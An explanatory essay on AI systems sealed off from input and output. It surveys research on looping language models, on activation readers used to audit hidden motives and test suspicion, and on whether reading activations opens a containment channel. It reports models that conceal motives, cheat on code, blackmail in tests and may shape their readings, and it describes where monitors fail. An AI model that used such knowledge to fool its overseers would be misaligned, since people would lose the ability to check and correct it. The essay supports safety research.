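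A sealed AI, like the disconnected cortex, has no designed inputs or outputs, but the two differ in several ways. The surgery also removed signals from deeper in the brain that help keep the cortex awake, which is probably why it fell into slow waves. Software doesn't need such signals. A plain language model stops when it has no tokens to process, while one that runs in a loop on its own output keeps doing the same kind of arithmetic. The slow waves therefore give no reason to expect a sealed model to drift into something like sleep.

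The fading hypothesis doesn't carry over directly to AI models either, because it depends on a brain that keeps learning, and a deployed model's weights normally stay fixed. With fixed weights, a model can't gradually unlearn its goals when nobody responds. The text it feeds itself might still lose direction, but that needs to be tested.

Access to a model can also be much more detailed than access to a brain. Colombo and colleagues recorded from 19 electrodes on the scalp, and each point in a functional MRI scan averages over a block of tissue about three millimetres wide. Someone with operator access to an unencrypted model can copy every activation exactly. They can also restart the copy with a keyboard attached and question it, which nobody can do with a hemisphere. But the copy's answers would show only what the original would have said under the same conditions, and the original would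 still have received no message.

The imagery test also depends on the patient's cooperation. A patient who ignores the instruction produces the same blank scan as one who never heard it, and a patient who wanted to mislead the researchers could imagine the house when the true answer was "yes". This hardly mattered with the patients, who wanted to be reached, but an AI sealed because its overseers distrusted it might ignore instructions or give false answers. The overseers would need a way to read its activations that didn't depend on its cooperation.

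## A language model left running with nobody to talk to

A sealed model's weights stay fixed, but the text it feeds itself could still become not worth reading. Several groups have studied what language models write when left running without a task or a user.

The program keeps a self-feeding loop going by opening a new turn whenever the model produces a stop marker, and by deleting or summarising the oldest text when the length limit is near. In most experiments, the program runs two copies of a model and gives each copy the other's replies as if a user had written them. No person has to take part, so this arrangement could also run inside a sealed system.

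### Two copies in conversation

In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card (a report on how a model was tested) for Claude Mythos Preview. It reports that, for this model and several earlier ones, the company ran 200 conversations of 30 turns between two copies, starting from variants of the instruction "You may act freely in this open-ended context". Some pairs invented a small task at the start but dropped it within a few turns. 55 per cent of the Mythos Preview conversations ended in coherent but circular talk about being unable to finish. In one, the copies wrote a sonnet together, said goodbye, promised to stop and then sent more emoji. Most conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 shrank to single emoji.

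The best-known result of this kind came a year earlier, in the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic again ran 200 conversations of 30 turns. In at least 90 per cent of them, the copies soon began discussing consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by turn 30 most were writing about cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emoji or blank space. The word "consciousness" appeared about 96 times per conversation, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state. An attractor is a state that a system tends to reach from many starting points and then stays in. Anthropic said it had not trained the model to behave this way.

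This ending appeared in 32 per cent of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4.1, and in none between models from the 4.5 generation onward. Consciousness was the main topic in 72 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations but in fewer than 5 per cent of Mythos Preview's. Part of that drop may come from how the conversations were labelled, because half of Mythos Preview's centred on uncertainty, usually about the model's own experience.

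When Anthropic let the Opus 4 copies end the conversation, the copies ended it after about seven turns, before reaching the bliss state. The mystical endings therefore depended partly on a program that repeatedly prompted them for another turn. If the program on a sealed machine stopped when the model produced a stop marker, the machine would soon hold only an inactive file.

Other companies' models have their own habits. A February 2026 post, *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, describes conversations between two copies of the same model, started from five open-ended prompts. GPT-5.2 kept designing frameworks and procedures, while Grok drifted into ornate mystical language. The comments on the post include doubts about one set of runs, because the copies of Claude Opus 4.5 seemed to know at once that they were two AIs, which the stated instructions didn't tell them.

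Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, tried to measure these habits. They had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, sometimes against a copy of themselves. They converted each reply into a vector of 384 numbers and compared where the debates ended. For model A, with B as its nearest neighbour, their separation score is

S(A) = d²(A, B) / W(A)

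Here d² is the average squared distance between A's end points and B's, and W(A) is the average squared distance of A's end points from their own centre. Ko and Geiping read any score above 1 as a sign of separate regions, and all eight models score between 1.50 and 4.08. But this score can never be below 1, because

d²(A, B) = W(A) + W(B) + (distance between the centres)²

Two models with the same centre and spread would score 2, and four of the eight score lower. The repeated runs are better evidence. Selected models returned to similar regions with three different random seeds, and the models still separated when Ko and Geiping replaced the supporter and opponent roles with a neutral one.

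### One model with a notebook

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran a single model in a loop, where each cycle ended with a private note that became the input to the next. The model could store and search memories and send messages to a human operator, who replied but didn't start conversations. The instructions included "You have no external task and can do what you want". Szeider ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run, and sorted the 18 runs by what the model mainly did.

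| Model | Built a project | Ran experiments on itself | Philosophised about itself | Messages to the operator per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.3 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7.7 |

In one run, OpenAI's o3 studied how ants find short routes by following scent trails. It proposed an algorithm that adds a repellent scent, analysed a small case mathematically and wrote a program to test the idea. It could not run the program, so it spent the last cycle working through the code in text and listed four bugs. In one of its runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly predicted its own first action in the next cycle. Opus 4.1 wrote about identity and paradox in all three runs.

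No model requested more capabilities or tried to keep running after its session. This is mildly reassuring for containment, though the models had little opportunity to try in ten cycles with a few harmless tools.

The models that wrote most about themselves also wrote most to the operator, and his replies sometimes changed what they worked on. After he questioned a link that Opus 4.1 had drawn to Gödel's theorems, the model moved on to scientific theories of consciousness. A sealed model would get no such replies, so the o3 runs are the most relevant here, because o3 sent fewer than one message per run on average and still kept to its projects. These runs are better evidence that a model in a loop can sustain a line of work than the conversations between copies, where the models dropped their invented tasks within a few turns. But the two set-ups differ in several ways, including the memory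 store and the instruction to explore, so nobody can tell which difference kept o3 working on its projects.

### Why the text drifts or repeats

One explanation is that a loop amplifies small biases. If a model made each reply 10 per cent more effusive than the last, the thirtieth would be about 17 times as effusive as the starting text (1.1³⁰ ≈ 17.4). Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares the bliss state to a game in which an image generator keeps copying its own pictures until they become caricatures. The explanation fits Opus 4 well, but it doesn't always hold. When Ko and Geiping gave two copies neutral roles, their opinions settled at a steady level instead of becoming ever more extreme.

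Text can also persist by reproducing itself. In *Self-Replicating Prompts for Large Language Models*, Stenzel, Zorn and colleagues let models communicate only with themselves or with other models. They found that the text tended to evolve into passages that make any model reading them write something similar. Farewells are a good example, since people usually answer a goodbye with another goodbye. Ko and Geiping also cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which a model paraphrased its own paraphrases until it was alternating between two versions.

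Szeider's study contains an unplanned test of how strongly earlier text affects a model. After the tenth cycle, he gave each run's history to all six models in turn and asked each to rate its own experience from 1 (none) to 10 (as rich as a human's). Grok 4 gave itself 1 when it continued its own histories, but an average of 9.3 when it continued Claude Sonnet 4's. GPT-5 never averaged above 3.7 on any model's histories. So some models adopt the character of the text they are given much more readily than others. The ratings don't show whether anything in the loop has experiences, since the same history could score anywhere from 1 to 9.

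Adding a different model doesn't reliably break the pattern. *Where does Sonnet 4.5′s desire to “not get too comfortable” come from?* describes a conversation in which Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2 exchanged increasingly ornate metaphors about consciousness. Repeating a fixed message may work better. When Anthropic had a user send Mythos Preview nothing but "hi", the model wrote serial stories with recurring characters for 50 to 100 turns before its replies shrank to emoji or a "hi" of its own. The repeated message added no information, but it never echoed the model's own text. A timer inside a sealed machine could send the same message, although nobody has compared the two arrangements directly.

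The way the program picks tokens should matter too. Most programs have a setting called temperature, T, by which they divide the model's scores before converting them into probabilities:

p_i = e^(s_i/T) / Σ_j e^(s_j/T)

If two tokens compete and their scores differ by 1, the leader has a 73 per cent chance at T = 1 and a 99.3 per cent chance at T = 0.2. At T = 0 the program always takes the leader. If a program running at T = 0 also shows the model only the last L tokens, the same L tokens always lead to the same continuation, so once any stretch of L tokens recurs, everything after it repeats for ever. With a vocabulary of V tokens there are only V^L possible stretches, so a repeat must come eventually. For V = 100,000 and L = 1,000 that number is 10^5000, so the proof is no use for predicting when a real run will repeat. Researchers have seen loops begin within 30 turns, and these must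 have other causes.

Szeider set temperatures between 0 and 0.2 and didn't vary them. Low temperatures don't seem to explain why some models did the same thing three times, since Grok 4 ran at 0 and did three different things, while Opus 4.1 ran at 0.2 and always philosophised. Hosted models can give slightly different answers even at 0, and the operator's replies could also have made the runs differ.

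Running out of context space probably didn't cause these results. Szeider's program kept the full history, and even Sonnet 4, the wordiest model, produced only about 120,000 characters per run, or roughly 30,000 tokens, well within its limit. Thirty turns of conversation should normally fit too. The drift therefore began before any program had to delete old text, so these experiments don't show what effect deleting or summarising it would have. Deletion might free a model from a loop by removing the repeated text, or it might remove the only record of what the model had been working on.

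Researchers have tested the starting instruction more thoroughly. In the February post, copies of GPT-5.2 that were forbidden to design frameworks or protocols had still produced a branching decision procedure by turn 22. When asked to talk about climbing, without the ban, the copies ended up repeating two short lines about how climbing gyms grade their routes. With both the ban and the topic, all three runs stayed on climbing, though in oddly technical detail. Bricknell (2026) found in *Mapping LLM attractor states* that the opening content largely determined where conversations with the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 ended up. But in about 13 per cent of Anthropic's automated tests of Opus 4, the model reached the bliss state within 50 turns despite having a specific task or role.

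Training also changes how the conversations end. The February post examined OLMo, an open model with published intermediate versions. At one point in the stage where OLMo learns from example answers, all five conversations ended in word-for-word repetition. After training on which of two answers people prefer, the topics became more varied. Late in a further stage that rewards good answers, four of the five conversations ended in short meditative phrases. Many of OLMo's loops consisted of polite offers of help, which it must have learned largely from being trained as an assistant. This counts against the author's suspicion that models in a loop return to how they behaved before assistant training.

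### From these experiments to a sealed model

All of these researchers saved the text and read it, whereas a sealed model would have no reader. Saving the text does not by itself change what a model writes, because each forward pass depends on the weights and the text so far, which are the same whether or not a program keeps a record.

What a model writes could depend on whether the starting text implies an audience. Szeider's instructions mentioned an operator who hosted the system, and Sonnet 4 wrote to him eight times in a typical run. Copies of Mythos Preview opened by remarking that someone had set them up to talk. Models might write something very different if the starting text gave no hint of an experimenter, or stated that nobody would ever read the result.

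A cleaner experiment would run one model alone, with no operator and no tools. Some runs would start from a single marker and others from a task. Within each group, researchers would tell the model in some runs that people would read its text, in others that nobody would, and in the rest nothing about readers. They would vary the temperature and the method of shortening the text separately, and let each run continue long after its opening had dropped out of the context window. To come close to having no record, they could save only the starting text, the settings and the random numbers, and recompute a sample of the runs later. The recomputed text would be identical to the original if the hardware gave exactly repeatable results.

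They should also test what the model can still do. They could copy the running state at intervals and give the copy an ordinary question, or ask it to resume the original task. A model whose output has shrunk to repeated emoji may still respond sensibly to something new, because its weights haven't changed. In one conversation in the February post, two copies of Opus 4.5 exchanged blank messages for several turns until one remarked that the silence had become a loop. The activations behind those blank messages may still have been informative.

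## Reading a model's activations when its output is cut off

If operators disconnect a model's text output but can still copy its activations, they can recover the text, because the first vector at each position shows which token the program picked at the previous position. Recovery is simpler when the model's output is fed back to it as input, because the text is already in memory.

Researchers build activation readers to find information that a model's text leaves out. For example, a model may choose a rhyme before writing the line that leads up to it, or treat a request as a test without mentioning it. Operators can record activations without the model's cooperation, whereas researchers needed patients to cooperate in a brain scanner. If the model runs under encryption, however, the recorded activations look random and an activation reader can't interpret them.

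### Asking questions about an activation

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. An Activation Oracle is a copy of the model under study with a small set of extra trained weights. It is unrelated to the oracles that Armstrong and O'Rourke wanted to keep from manipulating people.

1. Operators run the target model on some text, such as a film review, and copy three vectors from layer 18.
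2. They write a prompt for the Activation Oracle that contains the layer number, three question marks as placeholders, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"
3. The Activation Oracle starts to process this prompt. After its second layer, software adds one copied vector to the vector at each placeholder.
4. The remaining layers process the altered vectors together with the question, and the Activation Oracle answers in ordinary words.

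Step 3 is activation injection, applied here to the reader and not to the model it reads. Copied vectors vary greatly in length, so the software rescales each one first:

h′ = h + |h| × v / |v|

Here h is the placeholder's own vector, v is the copied vector, and the bars stand for length. If h has length 10 and v has length 250, the software shrinks v to length 10 and adds it to h.

Karvonen and colleagues trained the Activation Oracle on about a million examples of three kinds. The first kind came from conversations in which the target model had standing instructions, for instance to talk like a pirate, and the question was about its tone or its constraints. The second kind turned seven ordinary classification tasks into yes/no questions, such as whether a statement was true. In the third kind, the Activation Oracle received activations from a short run of text and had to predict up to 20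 tokens just before or after it. This last task can use any text because it needs no labels.

The tests were harder because the answer often didn't appear in the text. Other researchers had fine-tuned 20 models (trained them further on a narrow set of examples) to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. The Activation Oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time using activations from replies that didn't give it away, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier technique for interpreting activations. With models that followed coded instructions without revealing them, the gap was only 59 per cent to 52 per cent. On one of the three secret-keeping tasks, a technique that used only the model's text did better than the Oracle.

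Karvonen and colleagues also looked for misalignment that fine-tuning had introduced. They took six models trained to give risky financial advice, give bad medical advice or recommend dangerous sports, and ran each on harmless prompts. They subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, gave the Activation Oracle the difference, and asked it to describe what was happening in the text. An auditing program then guessed from the replies what the fine-tuning had done. It scored 2 out of 5 on average, which means it identified the subject, such as risky finance, but did not detect that anything was wrong with the model. Only one of the six models misbehaved outside its subject, so there may have been little more to find.

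Reading a model's activations is a poor substitute for asking it questions. In another test, three open models had learned biographies of 100 fictional people. Given activations from a sentence containing only a person's name, the Activation Oracles got about 14 per cent of the details right, compared with about 5 per cent for untrained copies. The models gave the right answer more than 80 per cent of the time when asked directly.

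### Nearby text and invented answers

An activation carries much information about the words around it, so an activation reader could recover those words and then answer as anyone who had read them would. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, call this text inversion. Operators who already have the text would learn nothing from such an answer. Unlike a high score on the mood of film reviews, the results on secret words and biographies partly meet this objection, because the text contained neither the words nor the biographies.

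To train an Activation Oracle not to rely on text inversion, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question was hard to answer from the words of the first part but might be answerable from the activations behind them. Together with three other changes, this raised the score on their set of tests from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. They call the gain in capability marginal. The new oracle improved more at following instructions and avoiding vague answers, though it still frequently made things up.

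Karvonen and colleagues didn't train their Activation Oracles to express doubt, so readers can't tell a guess from a finding by its wording. One remedy is to ask the same question ten times, with some randomness in the answers, and keep an answer only if it comes up at least eight times. On the secret words, this raised accuracy from 46.6 to 94.3 per cent, but only 19.4 per cent of cases passed the filter. In 100 cases, operators would get about 19 answers, about 18 of them right, and no answer for the other 81.

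The opposite error happens too. On a yes/no question about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), an Activation Oracle was right only half the time, because it nearly always answered "no". Yet it gave "yes" a higher probability in a randomly chosen true case than in a randomly chosen false one 83 per cent of the time (an AUC of 0.83). Guessing would give 50 per cent.

Asking ten times doesn't help if the reader misses the same thing every time. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, fine-tuned copies of one model to hide one of five words, then trained Activation Oracles on the activations of different copies. The obvious guess is that an Activation Oracle would do best with a model that hid the same word as the one it had trained on. These are the results for the clearest case, models that gave helpful hints and had trained on nothing but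 the guessing game:

| The Activation Oracle had trained on | Named the exact word | Came close in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| Models hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

A simple classifier could still find the word in the Activation Oracle's own activations, but the later layers, which produce the answer, suppressed it. Perhaps this reader learned in training to ignore something that was in the background of every example and hardly ever part of the right answer. With models that refused even to give hints, every reader did worse and the gaps between readers were smaller. Operators could guard against such a blind spot by comparing readers with different training, but only if they still have more than one reader.

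### Turning an activation into text and back

If operators ask whether a model believes that the user is Russian, the question itself can lead a reader of the model's activations to invent a plausible yes. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders avoid this problem by describing an activation without being given a question. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) build each autoencoder from two additional copies of the target model.

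1. The verbalizer receives one activation, in place of a token in a fixed prompt, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
2. The reconstructor receives only the description and produces a vector from it.
3. A program measures the squared distance between this vector and the original activation. The smaller the distance, the more reward the verbalizer gets for its description, and the same comparison trains the reconstructor to come closer.

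The score is the share of the variation between activations that survives the round trip:

score = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

A reconstructor that always returned the mean activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The autoencoders in the paper reach 0.6 to 0.8.

This score doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. The two copies could in principle develop a private code, and in some early runs the text turned to gibberish while the score went up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on summaries of ordinary text written by Claude Opus 4.5, so that the descriptions would begin as plain English. They later checked for a code by paraphrasing finished descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most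 of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

An experiment with a couplet provides evidence that the descriptions are related to the model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 had to rhyme with "grab it", and the description of its activation at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference between the two to the model's activation. The second line then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This success rate is modest, but editing a description unrelated to the model's plans should not have had this effect.

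The descriptions have also pointed researchers to faulty training data they weren't looking for. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned that language well before the model wrote any of it, which suggested that the model was fixated on what it took to be the user's native language. Anthropic then found training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

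### What the autoencoders found in an audit

In a harder test, Anthropic used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Its training had included documents about an invented Oxford study, which claimed that the programs used to reward AI models share 52 odd preferences, such as one for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to satisfy most of these preferences and to conceal why. An automated auditor had to discover the motive behind the odd behaviour. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with an autoencoder and less than 3 per cent with other tools.

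This result is less encouraging for a sealed system for two reasons. First, the auditor could talk to the model. In a typical success, it got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then read the activations behind the reply. Operators of a sealed model would have to do this with a copy. Second, the autoencoder began as a copy of the model under audit, so its own weights contained knowledge of the invented study. Some of what it wrote about the study may have come from those weights rather than from the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention this knowledge and think training drew it out. The choice of layer also mattered. Autoencoders that read a later layer mentioned individual preferences but not the motive behind them.

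Descriptions often get details wrong. One quoted a phrase, "Wearing my white jacket", that wasn't in the text. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked descriptions against the text, claims about its general theme were right more often than specific claims, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. Further training didn't reduce the rate of false claims. Anyone with the text can catch a false quotation, but a claim that the model suspected something can't be checked this way.

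The autoencoders are also slow. Each activation takes about 500 tokens to describe, so describing the activations at just one layer for every token in a self-feeding loop would take about 500 times as much text as the loop produced. Operators would have to choose which activations to describe.

### The words a model is ready to say

In July 2026 another Anthropic team published a technique that needs no second language model. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ask which words an activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. They work out how a tiny change in an activation h at layer ℓ would alter the final layer's vectors at that position and all later ones, and average the effect over a thousand texts:

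J_ℓ = average of (change in h_final at t′) / (change in h_ℓ at t), for t′ at or after t

The result is a Jacobian matrix, J_ℓ. Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ gives a vector like those in the last layer, which the model's usual final step converts into a ranking of tokens. The averaging removes what is specific to one text and leaves the words that the activation tends to lead to. This Jacobian lens still works when the output is disconnected, because all of the arithmetic happens before a token leaves the machine.

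When a model processes the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" partway through the layers, though the model writes only "8". When researchers replaced the spider pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that such patterns make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. After researchers deleted the most active ones, the model still wrote fluently and picked facts out of passages, but it lost almost all its ability to reason in several steps. The lens seems to show a small but important part of what a model is doing, and does not show the rest. It also displays only single tokens, so it can miss an idea that takes a phrase to express.

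Gurnee and colleagues call this part a workspace, after a theory of how the human brain makes information available for speech and reasoning. They take no position on whether models have experiences. Two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory address the question of consciousness in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026).

The lens detected the hidden motive in a model trained to satisfy the same invented preferences. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 tokens even for a question like "What is 17 times 23?", and never appeared for an ordinary model. But the researchers knew to look for those two words. An auditor who didn't would have to notice them in a list made up mostly of words like "chat" and "assistant".

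A second model had learned to cheat on programming tasks. Before it answered ordinary coding requests, the lens showed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud". Gurnee and colleagues found many of the same words in an earlier version of the model, which had only trained on documents about cheating and hadn't yet learned to cheat. A sinister word in the lens may therefore reflect what a model has read and isn't enough to establish what the model will do.

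### Can a reader tell when a model suspects a test?

A model that recognises a safety test may behave well only while the test lasts, so overseers have a particular reason to care about suspicions it doesn't voice. Claude models have sometimes remarked that a scenario looked staged, but a model that says nothing may still suspect a test. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested less often than Opus 4.5 (2.3 per cent of the time against 11 per cent), yet recognised tests far more often when asked afterwards (45.5 per cent against 12.5 per cent).

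Anthropic's autoencoders found signs that the model suspected it was being tested in 16 per cent of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, though it never voiced this suspicion. The figure was 26 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and under 1 per cent in real conversations. The method produces a description for each of 50 randomly chosen tokens in a transcript and counts the transcript if any description refers to a test.

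Nobody can check the measure against what the model actually believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether it changed as expected. Rewriting the tests to be more realistic tended to lower it. Pushing the activations towards the idea of a test raised it, and pushing them away lowered it. But the percentages aren't estimates of how often the model was suspicious. In one test, where the model was tempted to blackmail an engineer, the autoencoder registered suspicion less often than the model openly stated it, because the 50 tokens usually didn't include the model's statement.

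The lens gives more direct evidence that a model's suspicion of being tested can affect its behavior. In a similar blackmail test, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was still reading the emails. Sonnet 4.5 normally never resorts to blackmail in this test, but it sometimes did when the researchers suppressed the patterns for these and related words.

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put the sign § in its answer whenever it took a request for a test, and not to mention testing in its written reasoning. The sign gave them an approximate label for whether the model took each request for a test. They then tried to predict the sign from activations recorded before it appeared, using tools built on the original model, in which the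 sign had no such meaning.

| Tool | Best median AUC over four sets of requests |
|---|---|
| Linear probes (simple classifiers) | 0.661 |
| Jacobian lens | 0.717 |
| Activation Oracle | 0.632 |

Given one request that led to the sign and one that didn't, the best tool would rank them correctly about 72 times in 100. These figures overstate how well the tools work, since each is the best result from at least ten ways of using the tool. On one of the four sets, no tool did clearly better than guessing. The Activation Oracle's extra training added little, since a copy without it reached 0.580.

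The sign is an imperfect standard. It appeared on nearly every question from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but on only 5 per cent of the prompts in HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests. The model seems to have responded more to the format of exam questions than to hints that someone was probing its ethics. Donnelly and colleagues studied one model and didn't try an autoencoder. They regard their case as an easy one because the model relied on obvious cues.

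These results don't contradict Anthropic's. The autoencoders show that suspicion is more common in one batch of transcripts than in another, whereas Donnelly and colleagues looked at single requests. The overseers of a sealed system would be watching only that system and would want to know about particular moments, so Donnelly and colleagues' disappointing result is more relevant to them.

### What sealing does to a reader

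All of these tools depend on data from the model, and operators can collect most of it before the seal. If the weights then stay fixed, a tool trained on that data still fits the model. However, the sealed model could produce text unlike the text used to train the tool. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their autoencoders on a corpus that was about 95 per cent ordinary documents, while models left in a loop have drifted into rows of emoji and blank messages. Nobody seems to have tested whether these tools work on the activations from such text.

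If the sealed system keeps learning, its weights change, and a vector that represented one idea may come to represent another. Readers have still worked after small changes. Karvonen and colleagues trained every Activation Oracle on an original model and then used it on fine-tuned copies, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw "good transfer" between versions of Claude, though they add that they didn't study this carefully. But fine-tuning a model to hide a word changes it only slightly compared with months of learning on its own, and no published result shows how much a model can change before a reader stops working.

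Operators who hold the hardware can copy the new weights and train a new reader, but it may not be better than the old one. In Bersia and Gaintseva's experiment, the reader trained on the original model did far better than the one trained on the altered model. It seems wise to keep both readers, and where their outputs differ, operators at least know that something has changed.

They can also test for drift by periodically running a copy of the sealed model on texts with known properties and checking whether the reader still answers correctly. An autoencoder can provide a warning with less work, because its reconstruction score can be calculated without knowing the right answers. If the score falls, the activations no longer resemble those the autoencoder was trained on. A steady score is weaker evidence, since a description can be good enough to rebuild an activation and still contain false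 claims.

### What would the states of a closed-off system be about?

Reading an activation as "a tree" is a claim about what the activation represents. Few people would find that claim odd for a model trained on human writing, but it is harder to justify for a system that has never had any contact with the world.

Hilary Putnam considered a similar case in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). He imagined brains that had always lived in a vat, connected to a computer that gave them the experience of an ordinary world. The arrangement had come about by chance, so no programmer who knew about real trees had set it up. Putnam asked whether such a brain is thinking about trees when it has the thought "there is a tree".

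Putnam argued that a brain in a vat couldn't refer to real trees or vats. In his view, a picture or word refers to something only if it has the right kind of causal connection to it, so resemblance isn't enough. If an ant crawling over sand happens to trace a line that looks like Winston Churchill, it hasn't drawn Churchill, because it has never had anything to do with him. Similarly, if the brain's word "tree" refers to anything, it refers to the images in its experience or to whatever in the computer produces them. Putnam concluded that such a brain could never correctly think "I am a brain in a vat", because its word "vat" wouldn't refer to vats.

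Putnam applied the same reasoning to a computer that chats about apples but has no senses or limbs. Two such machines could go on talking to each other even if the rest of the world disappeared. Their only connection to apples would be through their programmers' knowledge, which he thought was far too weak for their words to refer to apples.

A language model has a stronger link to apples than those machines do, because it learned from an enormous number of sentences by people who had seen and eaten them. Philosophers still disagree about whether that is enough for the model to mean apples by "apple". If it is, sealing the model shouldn't change what it means, at least for a while, just as someone whose brain was put in a vat last night would presumably still mean trees by "tree" this morning.

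The true counterpart of Putnam's brain in a vat would be a system that had learned everything inside a closed simulation. Operators could match its states to the simulation's records and find, say, that one pattern is active whenever object 41 is near. A decoder built on such matches could predict the system's behaviour well. But if it labelled the pattern "tree" because a programmer had given object 41 that name, the label would reflect the programmer's knowledge, not the system's. On Putnam's view, the pattern is about object 41. Philosophers who think meaning depends only on what goes on inside a thinker would reject his argument, but they would still need to explain how anyone outside could discover the meaning.

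Activation Oracles and autoencoders both start as copies of the model they read, and they can answer in English because that model could already use English. A copy of a system that had developed in a simulation without human language would lack this ability. The Jacobian lens would show only the system's own output symbols, and people would have to work out separately what those meant.

### Is reading an output channel?

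Reading a sealed model's activations raises a containment concern because it lets information out, though it can look safe because operators put nothing in.

1. When people read a model's activations, what they come to believe depends on the model's internal state.
2. Reading is therefore a channel out of the system, even if nobody thinks of it as one.
3. When people act on what they read, the model affects the world through them, as the boxed AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's example did through Alice.

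The argument is sound within its limits, and attaching an activation reader to a machine gives it a designed output again. A 500-token description from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens could carry up to about 8,300 bits through that output, more than 400 times as much as twenty yes/no answers.

One reply is that a channel is dangerous only if the system can choose what goes through it. A thermometer gives people information about the weather, but the weather can't use it to persuade anyone. Training has shaped a model's text to affect readers, while its activations are by-products of computing that text. The model still has some control over them. When Anthropic told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, the Jacobian lens showed "orange" and "fruits". The model was poor at suppressing ideas. When it was told not to think about something, the idea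 still showed up much more than if nobody had mentioned it. In those experiments the model was following an explicit request, so they don't show whether any model would shape its activations for a reader's benefit without being asked.

Another reply is that a sealed system can't observe how its overseers react to its readings, so it can't learn which ones impress them. This holds only if the overseers don't let the readings affect training. If they kept retraining the system until its readings looked good, they would be selecting for good-looking readings, which may or may not come with good behaviour. Training can change what a reader displays. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to give principled answers when someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. Afterwards, words like "honest" also appeared in the lens during uninterrupted tasks. The model's behaviour improved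 too, and when the researchers removed the new patterns, it mostly went back to what it had been before the training.

A system might also expect to be inspected without ever having seen an inspection, because models learn from published research, including research on activation readers. If a superintelligence expected this, no reading of its activations would be entirely trustworthy. This is less of a worry with present models, and the reader's own mistakes are a more immediate danger than manipulation through it.

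Operators can also narrow the channel by choosing a few yes/no questions in advance and reading only the answers, as they could with the text of an unsealed copy. But such a list would probably not have included whether the model thought an English-speaking user was secretly Russian, and free-form descriptions led Anthropic to the faulty data. If nobody reads anything, the channel is closed, but the overseers also learn nothing about what the model is doing.

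## Addressing a model through its activations when its input is cut off

Operators who hold the hardware can write to a model's memory as well as read it. If a sealed model runs in a loop that feeds its output back to it, they could add a sentence to that text, but this would give the model an input again. Researchers have tested a less direct method, in which they leave the text unchanged, alter the activations while the model processes it, and ask the model whether it noticed anything.

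### Adding a concept to an activation

Researchers first need a vector for the concept. For "bread", they can run the model on the request "Tell me about bread.", record the activation at one layer just before the reply begins, and subtract the average activation for the same request with other words. Whatever the requests have in common cancels out, and the difference, v, mostly represents bread. Later, while the model processes some unrelated text, they replace the activation h at a chosen layer with

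h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the injection. A real activation has thousands of numbers (5,120 in OLMo 3 32B, an open model), but two are enough to show the effect. Suppose the first tracks weather and the second tracks bread. If the activation for the bread request is (5, 3) and the average for other words is (5, 1), their difference is v = (0, 2). While the model reads a weather report, its activation is h = (4, 1). Most language models rescale a vector before the next layer uses it, so the last column shows h′ rescaled to length 1.

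| α | h′ = h + αv | h′ rescaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4, 1) | (0.97, 0.24) |
| 1 | (4, 3) | (0.80, 0.60) |
| 2 | (4, 5) | (0.62, 0.78) |
| 8 | (4, 17) | (0.23, 0.97) |

At α = 1 the weather component is still the larger one, but bread is stronger by α = 2. At α = 8 the weather component is still 4 before rescaling but small afterward, so the model may write about bread whatever the text was about.

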